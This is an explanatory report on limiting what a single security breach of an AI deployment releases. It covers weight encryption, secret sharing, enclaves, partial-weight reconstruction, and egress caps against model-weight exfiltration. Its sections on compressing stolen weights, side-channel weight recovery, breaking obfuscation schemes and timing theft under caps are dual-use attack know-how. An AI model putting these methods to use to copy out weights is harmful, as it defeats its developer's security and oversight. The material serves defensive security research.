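# Designing AI deployments so that a single security breach releases only limited capability

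## What a breach can release, and what gradual loss means

An AI deployment is the set of computers, accounts and people through which an organisation uses a trained model. The model consists of weights, the learned numbers that turn a question into an answer, and anyone who holds all of them can run the model without the developer. The deployment also includes the servers that run the weights, the customers who send questions, the software agents that act on the answers, and the staff who know how to build the next version. An attacker can break in at any of these points. Most security work tries to prevent break-ins, but an older line of work examines how much an attacker gets after one, and whether a designer can keep that amount small wherever the break-in occurs.

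### How a model is stored, served and queried

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a reference design. The model's owner encrypts the finished weights and stores them in the cloud, while a separate key management service holds the key. To start the model, a loading program on a server fetches the encrypted file, proves to the key service that it is the authorised program, receives the key and decrypts the weights into protected memory. Users send prompts, usually over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and the server runs each prompt through the weights and returns the output. Different organisations may run different parts of this process. Cohere, a company that hosts models, lists an infrastructure provider, a serving layer, a model provider and a service operator in its *Security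 Model* documentation. In a conventional set-up, any of these could read a customer's data.

Running a model requires every weight in unencrypted form. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged methods for computing on encrypted numbers too immature for models with hundreds of billions of weights or more. So encryption protects the file on the disk, but an attacker can still get the weights by obtaining the key or compromising the running machine. In an example they give, the owner keeps both the file and the key service under one cloud account. An attacker who controls that account's administrator login can grant themselves permission to decrypt the file and take the whole model. Because one login opens both, the storage and the key service form a single compartment (a part of the system whose compromise does not open the others).

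The weights are also held in more than one place. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists five environments: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public API, and copies that a customer runs on its own premises. If a copy in any one of them is poorly guarded, an attacker can steal the weights however well the others are protected.

### What an attacker can take

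Weights are the most valuable thing a thief can steal. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, as well as the developer's monitoring and usage rules.

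Query access gives an attacker much less. Someone with a stolen password or API key can query the model, but only at the rate the account allows and through the developer's filters. A breach can also expose the credentials held by an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task. These may include logins to a mailbox, a code repository or a customer database. An attacker who hijacks the agent learns little about the model but may gain extensive access to other people's systems.

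A breach can also release the text that the model produces. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against nation-states, lists outputs among the critical assets because a rival can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

Research knowledge is the hardest of the five to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the most valuable methods are small enough to leak in a conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. It also notes that stolen weights work at once for anyone with the hardware, while a stolen training method is of little use without computing power, data and engineers. A thief who has those, however, can apply the method to every model they build afterwards. The stakes are large because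 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023.

### The design goal

A single compromise, as the term is used from here on, is an attacker's control of one account, machine, person, credential or key. Call it *c*. The capability released, *R(c)*, is what the attacker can do with the model after the compromise that they could not do before it. If *C* is the set of all single compromises that a deployment allows, and *L* is a limit that the designer chooses, the goal is:

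*R(c)* ≤ *L* for every *c* in *C*.

The condition applies to the worst possible breach rather than the average one. If breaching a deployment's one administrator account releases everything, the deployment fails by as much as one with no compartments, even if breaching any of its ten thousand customer accounts releases almost nothing.

A breach releases capability only if it lets attackers do something they could not do before. Stealing a model's weights therefore releases nothing if the developer has already published them, and RAND leaves such models out of its analysis for that reason.

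The duration of a breach is easier to overlook. A hijacked account that the developer closes within an hour releases less than one that stays open for a year, so estimating *R(c)* requires an assumption about how long the attacker keeps access. That assumption should probably be pessimistic. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that intruders can go undetected for months or years, and in the worst case permanently.

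### Gradual and threshold loss

Suppose a developer's full capability is worth 100 units and five custodians share the job of guarding it. In a gradual design, each custodian runs a separate specialised model worth 20 units. In a threshold design there is one full model, and the developer splits its decryption key into five pieces so that any three rebuild it while two reveal nothing. (Cryptographers call this secret sharing.)

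| Custodians compromised | Released, gradual design | Released, threshold design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

With a limit of 25 units, both designs meet the goal, so the single-compromise test does not distinguish them. The difference appears only when a second and a third custodian are compromised.

The threshold design loses less on average only if custodians are hard to compromise. Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The gradual design then loses something in 41% of years and averages 10 units lost per year, while the threshold design loses anything in fewer than 1% of years and averages 0.9 units. At a 50% chance each, the two designs lose the same amount on average, and at 70% the threshold design averages 84 units lost, compared with 70 for the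 gradual design.

The result depends even more on the assumption that custodians are breached independently. Suppose there is also a 5% yearly chance that some common flaw, such as a shared software supplier, opens three custodians at once. This adds about 5 units to the threshold design's expected yearly loss, several times its previous total, and just under 3 to the gradual design's. The threshold design still loses less on average, but nearly all of its remaining risk now comes from a single event that releases everything.

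The average loss also doesn't show how much capability an attacker needs to cause serious harm. If serious harm requires the full model, repeated 20-unit losses may be tolerable, and the gradual design is safer than its average suggests. If 20 units are enough, the gradual design fails in two years out of five. The threshold design has another weakness that the table does not show. An attacker who has secretly obtained two pieces of the key has released nothing so far, but needs only one more compromise to release the full model. The guarantee against a single compromise therefore holds only if nobody has already obtained two pieces.

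### Where the idea comes from

Both designs descend from principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight rules for building systems used by many people. One rule, least privilege, is that every program and every user should hold only the permissions the job requires. They wrote that this mainly "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error." Least privilege tends to produce gradual loss when applied across a deployment, because each stolen account carries only its own small set of permissions.

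Another principle is separation of privilege, which is credited to an observation by R. Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people so that no single deception or betrayal can open it. Bank deposit boxes and nuclear launch controls work this way. This is the smallest threshold design, with two pieces that are both required.

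A less famous rule on the same list, least common mechanism, is to minimise whatever all users share and depend on. This is the rule that keeps the 5% event small in the arithmetic above.

Saltzer and Schroeder also compared information under uniform protection to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. A model's weights are protected this way by default, so anyone who obtains them can use any of the model's capabilities, which is what these designs are meant to prevent.

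### Limiting a breach and preventing one

Saltzer and Schroeder justified their rules by arguing that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so designers should reduce both the number of flaws and their seriousness. A measure can achieve one of these goals without the other. A second login factor makes an attacker less likely to take over an administrator's account, while cutting the account's permissions limits what an attacker could do with it. The two goals can also conflict, since dividing a system into five compartments to limit the damage from a breach gives an attacker five places to try.

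In its guidance, NIST assumes that the adversary will get in and stay. When it announced the current version, NIST said that much of the remedy is to impede lateral movement, the intruder's progress from the first machine to the next.

Most discussion of AI security uses the five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024, which measure prevention. A system at each level, SL1 to SL5, can probably withstand one class of attacker. RAND defined these classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by people, time and money. SL1 holds against an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. SL2 holds against one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000, and SL3 against ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or against a disgruntled insider. SL4 holds against the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, with about 100 specialists, a year and $10 million.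 SL5 holds against those agencies' top-priority operations, in which 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge work for years on up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues are working to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's vocabulary to research knowledge.

A security level therefore describes who is likely to get in but not what they would find, so two deployments at SL3 could differ enormously in *R(c)*. Some measures on the scale do limit a breach, however. The SL5 draft puts a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to hold even if the other defences fail.

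### Why capability resists a single number

The example used units for convenience, but real capability does not come in units. A model may be excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at laboratory chemistry, and an attacker may care about only one of the two. The same weights are also more useful to a skilled user with good tools than to a novice.

Worse, the capability released can grow after the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning on new examples, can add large gains at low cost. A thief with the weights can apply these techniques at any time, including ones invented after the developer estimated the risk. An account holder is mostly limited to the model as served.

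A designer can rank some compromises without measuring them. If an attacker could do everything with compromise B that they could do with compromise A, then B releases at least as much capability as A. By that test, stolen weights rank above a stolen account on the same model, provided the thief has hardware to run them. A stolen account and a hijacked agent's mailbox login cannot be ranked this way, because each allows things that the other does not. It seems more sensible then to treat *R(c)* as a list, with an entry and a separate limit for each kind of harm, though the entries would still be hard to estimate.

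### What the owner can take back

Once a developer discovers a stolen account and closes it, the attacker keeps the answers already collected but gets no more. At 1,000 queries a day, closing the account after three days rather than 300 limits the loss to 3,000 answers instead of 300,000. This is why fast detection is worth paying for, and why RAND's measures for SL3 include a limit on queries per credential. Revoking an agent's stolen credentials also stops further misuse, but it does not undo what the attacker has already done with them.

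Once model weights have been copied, the developer can't control what happens to the copy. Saltzer and Schroeder called keeping control of information after its release "putting strings on information", and found in 1975 that systems which attempted it were rare and incomplete. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recalled. Detecting a breach after the copy is complete may help the developer find the security flaw, but it doesn't affect the copy.

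The remedies left after a theft are mostly legal. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, noted in its study of openly available weights that monitoring their use is harder than monitoring an API. It also observed that takedown requests work better against large, heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. If a thief runs the model on their own machines, there is no data centre operator to receive a request.

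## Storing and dividing the weights

Since a developer cannot recall a copied model, the protection has to be in place wherever a copy exists.

### From training to serving

During training, the weights sit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The training software regularly saves a full copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. From there, copies go to the other environments where the model is used, and sometimes beyond them. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though the companies would probably scale this back.

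Storage is the easier part because a stored copy can stay encrypted. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists encryption and restricted storage locations among the company's measures, and requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by confining the weights to "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. The enclaves have no direct network connection to one another, so an intruder in one has no direct route to the next. Large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted physical media. But an enclave that serves the model holds the whole model, so the separation doesn't reduce what the first break-in releases.

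Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) explains that a model's weights must be decrypted to serve users, even inside protected hardware. RAND notes that most jobs involving the weights don't require anyone to read them freely. A developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers but offers no way to copy the model.

### Sharding

Operators already split large models into pieces, a practice called sharding, because the models don't fit in one chip's memory. Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights, which take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be spread over several chips, typically eight. Each chip can hold a run of consecutive layers (the successive stages of the calculation) or a slice of every layer.

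Qwen3-235B's weights can also be split by expert. It is a mixture-of-experts model in which each of the 94 layers has 128 alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to eight of them.

Sharding puts an eighth of the model on each chip. This creates compartments, as in the gradual design in the five-custodian example, only if different people and systems control the pieces. In practice the chips usually sit in one server, load their pieces from one file and share one administrator account, so a single compromise exposes all eight pieces. The chips also constantly exchange intermediate results, and the SL5 draft requires encryption on the links between them.

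### Encryption and secret sharing

Encryption is a threshold design that divides the model into two pieces, a file and a key. The file may run to terabytes, but a typical key is 32 bytes, short enough to copy onto a slip of paper. The SL5 draft puts keys in a dedicated part of the accelerator that the host computer cannot read.

Anyone who has already stolen the file needs only the key, so the threshold design in the five-custodian example splits the key by secret sharing. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a polynomial. The following 3-of-5 example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which replaces every result with its remainder after division by 17.

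Let the secret be 7. The owner picks two random numbers between 0 and 16, say 3 and 5, and forms:

*f(x)* = 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*² (mod 17)

The secret is *f*(0). Each custodian receives the value at a different point:

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

Three points determine a quadratic, so any three custodians can work out the curve and find its value at zero. For custodians 1, 2 and 3 the calculation is:

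*f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7

Suppose an attacker has only the first two shares, 15 and 16. The same formula gives *f*(0) = *f*(3) − 3, but the attacker does not know *f*(3). If it were 3, the secret would be 0, if it were 4, the secret would be 1, and so on through all 17 possibilities. For each possible secret, exactly one choice of the two random numbers would have produced the shares 15 and 16, and the owner was equally likely to make any of those choices. The two shares therefore leave every secret as likely as it was before, however much computing power the attacker has. A real system works the same way with a prime number larger than any possible key.

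Each share is as large as the secret. Five shares of a 470-gigabyte model would take up 2,350 gigabytes, so it makes more sense to split the encryption key. But somebody has to combine three shares before the model can run. An attacker who then compromises the machine that receives the rebuilt key or the decrypted weights gets everything. Secret sharing protects a model in storage, much as Anthropic's requirement that a second person approve access to the weights protects it from one dishonest employee.

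### What a fraction of the weights is worth

A shard contains real, usable weights, so its value to a thief has to be measured. The best evidence comes from attempts to shrink models to fit smaller machines. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, deleted experts from four open models and left everything outside the expert pools in place. In one condition they kept experts at random. In another they kept the set whose combined output best matched the full layer's output on sample problems. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen3-235B solved on a mathematics test and a coding test:

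| Experts kept | Maths, random | Maths, chosen | Coding, random | Coding, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.7 | 91.9 | not tested | not tested |
| 37.5% | 1.1 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 52.0 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 62.4 |
| 75% | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| 100% | 97.6 | 97.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A random three quarters of the experts solved no coding problems, but a well-chosen quarter solved nearly as many maths problems as the full model. Adjusting the weights of that quarter to make up for the missing experts raised its score to 94.7%. The threshold for random pieces is less sharp in GLM-4.5-Air, where a random half solved 27% of the maths problems, against 98% for the full model, and a random three quarters solved 22% of the coding problems, against 65%.

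Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, found the same pattern in Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model with 256 experts per layer. On 164 programming problems, the full model scored 89.0%. It scored 89.6% with a chosen half of its experts and 31.1% with a random half. But the chosen half lost 4.5 points on a second set of coding problems, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on general conversation rose from 5.2 to 12.0. An attacker who wants only one ability may therefore need only the experts that support it.

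To pick the right experts, a thief has to run the full model and record what each expert contributes. An intruder who controls the whole serving system can do this before copying anything, but someone who seizes one server out of several gets only what is on it. The quarter of the experts that Jha chose, plus the weights outside the experts, came to 10.9 billion of the model's 36 billion weights. Anyone setting a limit on how fast data can leave would therefore have to assume that an attacker needs less than the full file.

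A determined thief could probably get more from random pieces than their low scores indicate, because neither experiment retrained them. Jha retrained the chosen quarter on the full model's answers to 1,863 prompts. In under three hours on one desktop-sized machine, this raised the quarter's score on the first set of problems from 78.7% to 84.1%. A thief with a random half and a customer account could attempt something similar. But a damaged model gives the thief little new capability if they could already download a better one.

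### Rebuilding a missing part

A thief may also have all but a few of a model's layers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, studied this case where a vendor installs a model on a customer's premises, locks some layers in secure hardware and leaves the rest open for fine-tuning. Their simulated attacker knew the model's structure, gave the missing layers random weights and trained the resulting model on 51,000 examples of the complete model's answers.

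The outcome depended on which layers were hidden. With only the last layer of Llama2-70B hidden, the rebuilt model recovered 77.9% of the original's scores, averaged over a range of benchmarks. With the first two layers hidden, about 2.5% of the weights, it recovered 21.9%. Hiding the whole model gave 22.8%, so the exposed 97.5% of the weights did not help the attacker. Even the 21.9% overstates the rebuilt model's ability, because most of it came from tests with a few fixed answers, where guessing earns points. The model solved no coding problems and almost no maths problems.

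More data widened the gap between hiding the last layer and hiding the first. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of examples to 500,000 on the smaller Llama2-7B, recovery rose from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% with the first layer hidden.

The likely reason is that an error in an early layer passes through every later one, while an error in the last layer affects only the final step. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised, infinitely deep network. In real models, the boundary varies from model to model. Hiding any layer before about the fourteenth protected Llama2-7B well, but in the smaller Phi-2 only hiding the very first layers worked, and in the even smaller OPT-350M the best layers to hide were in the middle, so a vendor would have to test each model separately.

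The end of a model is also a poor part to keep secret because attackers may be able to recover the final layer without stealing any weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), researchers recovered the complete final layer of commercial models by sending queries through the API, with OpenAI's permission in the case of its models.

It is harder to say what happens when the attacker has much more than 500,000 examples. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) reports attempts to rebuild the locked parts of Qwen3-0.6B with up to 300,000 steps of training on the locked model's outputs. The amount of training needed was "not negligible" compared with training a similar model from scratch, though it was lower when the attacker's text resembled the text used to lock the model. This is encouraging for defenders, but recovery could still take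 much less training than starting from scratch. Qwen3-0.6B is also hundreds of times smaller than Qwen3-235B.

*Taylor Unswift* (2024) reports a similar test on Llama-3-8B. Resetting the protected weights and retraining them on public web text produced a model with a perplexity of 257, against 12.7 for the original. Perplexity can be misleading, because Jha's random half predicted code better than the full model but failed most of the programming problems. Still, a twentyfold increase almost certainly means the retrained model was broken. The test does not show that a longer attack would also fail.

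These experiments suggest that the value of stolen weights depends less on the share taken than on how hard it is to replace the rest. Hiding a few early layers can protect a model about as well as hiding all of it, at least against an attacker with a modest budget, but that protection then depends entirely on the security of the place where those layers are stored.

### Hardware enclaves

One candidate is a hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a feature of a chip, unlike the "weight enclaves" in the SL5 draft, which are networks. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an enclave as an isolated area of a computer that encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only for computation. It is meant to keep its contents secret even if an attacker controls the operating system. The hardware can also issue an attestation,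 a signed statement of which code it is running, and a key service can check this statement before releasing the key.

Enclaves protect against some important single breaches. Cohere notes that a dishonest infrastructure provider can otherwise read anything in the host's memory. With an enclave, the provider should get only encrypted data. The slowdown has become small. NVIDIA reports that its protected GPUs run at up to 98% of normal speed and that up to eight can work together. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin system that NVIDIA announced in January 2026 extends the protection to 72 GPUs.

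That is enough to hold a large model whole, which is convenient for serving but does not change the threshold. The enclave keeps the model from attackers outside it, but an attacker who defeats it can get the complete model. Thiergart and colleagues identified several gaps in this protection in March 2026. Vendors of commercial enclaves do not claim that they resist physical attacks. The memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a second enclave in the neighbouring CPU, so a flaw there could expose the GPU as well. Existing products also lack a way to stop an attacker from combining permitted operations that together leak data.

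Published attacks show that an enclave can leak without anyone breaking its encryption. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), researchers recovered weights of simple neural networks inside Intel's SGX enclave by observing side effects of the computation. They did not extend the attack to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They suggested that an attacker could start from a partial leak and rebuild the remaining weights by training, which is the threat Huang and colleagues tested.

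A flaw in an enclave's chip model affects every server that uses that model, and an attacker who can forge attestations could obtain the key from the key service. It therefore seems unwise to treat ten enclaves of the same make as ten independent compartments.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes designing the whole facility around this problem, with strict partitions, one-way data links and components mathematically proven correct. RAND says developers could build such centres with existing technology. The centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

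### Keeping part of a model in an enclave

Many customers' devices have only a CPU enclave, which is too slow to run a whole language model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes the usual compromise. The enclave disguises the private weights with a mathematical transformation and passes them to the ordinary GPU, which does the heavy multiplication. The enclave then converts the result back. The owner of the device can inspect everything on the GPU but should learn nothing useful from it.

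Removing the disguise must take much less computation than the multiplication it protects, and this requirement has repeatedly been the weak point of these schemes. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* describes an attack that broke one of them, ArrowCloak, by exploiting structure that its disguise had left in the weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports a successful attack on designs that save time by preparing their random masking values in advance, and calls the shortcut a fundamental flaw.

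*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) tested an attack called Collapse against five disguising schemes and found it more effective than the best earlier attack. The attacker also had the public model from which the protected one had been fine-tuned, and up to 1% of the data for its task. An attacker could realistically have this advantage against a company that has customised an open model, but would not have it against a leading developer whose base model has never been public.

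The level of security claimed for these designs varies. *LoREnc* (2026) describes a method that encrypts a subset of the weights and keeps the key in an enclave. The method is intended to provide practical resistance rather than a cryptographic guarantee, and its threat model excludes leaked keys and physical side channels. *SLIP* (2024) describes a method that splits each weight matrix between a secure, expensive machine and a cheap, exposed one, and states that the method is provably secure and does not reduce accuracy.

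On this evidence, withholding early layers has resisted attack better than disguising weights. In Huang and colleagues' work, the attacker got no benefit from the exposed layers when the first two were missing, whereas attackers who broke the disguises recovered the private weights. The comparison is rough, because attackers looked for mathematical flaws in the disguises but used only small amounts of training against missing layers.

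### Why fast serving works against division

Nearly all these ways of dividing a model produce threshold loss. With encryption and secret sharing, the designer sets the threshold exactly. With missing layers or random sets of experts, the threshold is somewhere short of the complete model, and retraining can move it. Dividing a model by subject, as in Jha's coding half, comes closest to gradual loss, since each piece works on its own but lacks other abilities. Designers can apply the same idea more deliberately with removable modules.

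Keeping the pieces of a model apart while it runs slows it down, and the delay depends on how the weights are divided. Suppose five custodians at different sites hold the 94 layers of a model like Qwen3-235B, and a message between any two sites takes 10 milliseconds. If each custodian holds a consecutive block of layers, every token needs five messages, including the one back to the start. These add 50 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to 20 tokens a second, before counting computation time. If each custodian instead holds a slice of every layer, they have to exchange results at least once per layer. The delay is then at least 0.94 seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take nearly eight minutes.

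Serving many users at once would make better use of the machines but would not shorten anyone's wait. Operators avoid the delay by putting the pieces next to each other, on fast links and under the same management, which removes the separation that division was supposed to provide. Division also makes the service less reliable, because it stops if one of five custodians goes offline. Each custodian would therefore need a spare, which adds another copy that could be stolen.

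A developer can accept these delays for a model that is in storage or runs only occasionally. But if a model has to answer customers within seconds, its complete weights will normally be in one place, unencrypted inside the chips, and whoever controls that place can use all of them.

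## Limiting how fast data can leave

An intruder on the serving machines has to copy the model's weights out to keep using the model after the developer shuts them out. A leading model's weights take up a terabyte or more, while a page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so answers still get through but copying out the model would take days or months.

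Ryan Greenblatt argued for upload limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), and estimated about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. Their main advantage is that they don't depend on how the attacker got in. As Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

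### What Anthropic has put in place

In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it announced "preliminary" egress controls around the environments that hold its model weights. At that stage, the controls worked partly by detecting unusually heavy outbound traffic, which can be a sign of theft, so that the company's security systems could block it. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. In the full report, Anthropic called the measure experimental and a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought might one day be necessary. The work had already been useful because it required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

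Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes network-level limits that make removing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither this description nor the earlier one gives the cap, so an outsider can't work out how long a theft would take. In both documents, Anthropic also excluded nation-state attackers, and insiders who can access the weights, from the threats its security programme was meant to stop.

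### How long a theft takes

If the weights take up *M* bytes, the thief can compress them by a factor *k*, the cap is *B* bytes per second and the thief can use a share *f* of the permitted traffic, the theft takes:

*T* = *M* / (*k* × *f* × *B*)

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte. If the thief can use all the permitted traffic, the times are:

| | 1 MB/s for the whole site | 100 kB/s for the whole site | 1 MB/s for each of 10,000 machines |
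|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 11.6 days | 116 days | 100 seconds |
| Compressed tenfold | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 10 seconds |

The last column shows why the cap has to cover the whole site. If ten thousand machines each leak 100 megabytes, about the size of a short video, they leak the complete terabyte. The cap also has to cover every way out of the site. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, lists the main connection, the networks that operators use to manage their machines, and covert channels.

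### How low the cap can go

A developer can't set the cap on outgoing data below what its customers need. Rinberg (2026) estimated in a LessWrong forum post, *text compression can help secure model weights*, that OpenAI produced about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model was about the same size. A cap just high enough for that traffic, around 11.6 MB/s, would let the whole model out in one day. A commenter using public figures put both the daily text per data centre and the weights at 1 to 10 terabytes, which leaves the ratio between them roughly unchanged.

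Another reader objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and Rinberg agreed. Under the cap, a thief who takes only a tenth of the traffic is harder to notice but needs ten days instead of one. Real caps would need some slack for busy hours, but a developer can allow short bursts and still limit the daily total.

The developer can lower the cap further by compressing the answers before they leave, since text compresses much better than weights. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to predict each next word and sent only the information needed to correct the predictions. Using versions of the model tuned to each subject, they shrank real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their size, which would stretch the one-day theft to 11 days. Asking the model to rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems as briefly as possible brought them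 down to about 3% of their size, and the theft would then take 33 days.

They also tried a much more extreme method. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer, then improves it by asking the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions. Only the ten one-bit replies have to leave, because the machines inside can compute the small model's questions. With Claude Haiku outside and Claude Opus inside, this closed 23–72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from Haiku revising its own answer rather than from Opus. Rinberg considers the method too unreliable for production.

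If it became reliable, it could make losses more gradual. Rinberg and colleagues suggest arranging models in layers, with the most capable at the centre, under the tightest cap on outgoing data. Weaker models further out would write the full answers. An intruder who broke into the outermost layer could quickly steal only the weakest model.

### How small the weights can get

Thieves can compress a model further than a company that compresses it to serve it cheaply, because the stolen file doesn't have to run in its compressed form. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight. They then restored it and retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text used to train the original. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 56.5% before compression. At 0.58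 bits per weight it scored 48.4%. The two compressed files are about 7 and 14 times smaller than the model would be with one-byte weights, so the tenfold compression in the table is a reasonable assumption for a small model.

The evidence for larger models is mixed. At 1.52 bits per weight, Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though Brown and colleagues retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They suspect that larger models compress better, because the weights of Llama-3-70B stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits each, but they didn't test how well the compressed model performed.

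They also estimated how long a theft would take from a public service with 100 million daily users. Their model had 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, and the thief could use only about one five-thousandth of the outbound traffic without standing out. Those assumptions give the following times:

| Daily output per user | Full weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
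| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

The type of output matters more here than compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that send finished images and speech to users, so that the tightest limit only has to let text through.

The thief's chance of finishing depends on how likely the developer is to notice the theft each day. Brown and colleagues assumed a daily chance of 0.1%, which would let a 188-day theft succeed 83% of the time. If the daily chance were 5%, that theft would almost never succeed, but one lasting 3.7 days would still succeed 83% of the time. A cap and good monitoring are therefore each much more useful when combined with the other.

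Making the weights themselves harder to steal has helped less. Training a model to resist compression raised the thief's costs by only 3–10%. Brown and colleagues also tested repeatedly rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces taken on different days don't fit together. They could undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder. Their most successful method was a hidden mark that records when and where a copy was made. The mark survived further training, but they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it, and it helps only after the theft.

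### How slow is slow enough

In reply to the reader who asked about failed requests, Rinberg divided thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, as when 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so people have time to respond. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have overtaken the stolen one by the time the theft is complete. On this view, the cap turns a fast theft into an intermediate one, which monitoring and incident response then have to detect and stop.

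Two years is probably far longer than necessary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. If that holds, a thief who needs 116 days to remove a newly released model would finish at about the time a comparable open-weight model was released, so the theft would release very little capability.

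If the thief compressed the data tenfold, the theft would take 11.6 days instead of 116, leaving the thief more than three months of the lead. To make the theft take four months again, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 10 kB/s. At four bytes per token, that is about 2,500 tokens a second, enough to serve about 60 people at 40 tokens a second each. Compressing the text sent to users tenfold would allow about 600 people, which might be enough for a research team but not for a public service.

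Four months is also only an average on an index that combines many abilities, so the lead in one dangerous ability could be longer. A thief who gets in while the developer is still testing the model privately could copy most of it before release.

The developer may also interrupt the theft halfway. This might release almost nothing, since a random half of the weights is probably worth little, unless the thief sent the most useful experts first. At 100 kB/s, the thief could send a quarter of the one-terabyte file in 29 days, even without compressing it.

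### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

A developer that serves fewer outsiders can set a much lower cap. The SL5 draft, published by the SL5 Task Force, applies this idea most strictly. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, describes the group as a project inside a non-profit, with more than 50 participants from AI laboratories, data centre operators, chip makers and national security. The draft's acknowledgements list Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security, although this doesn't imply endorsement.

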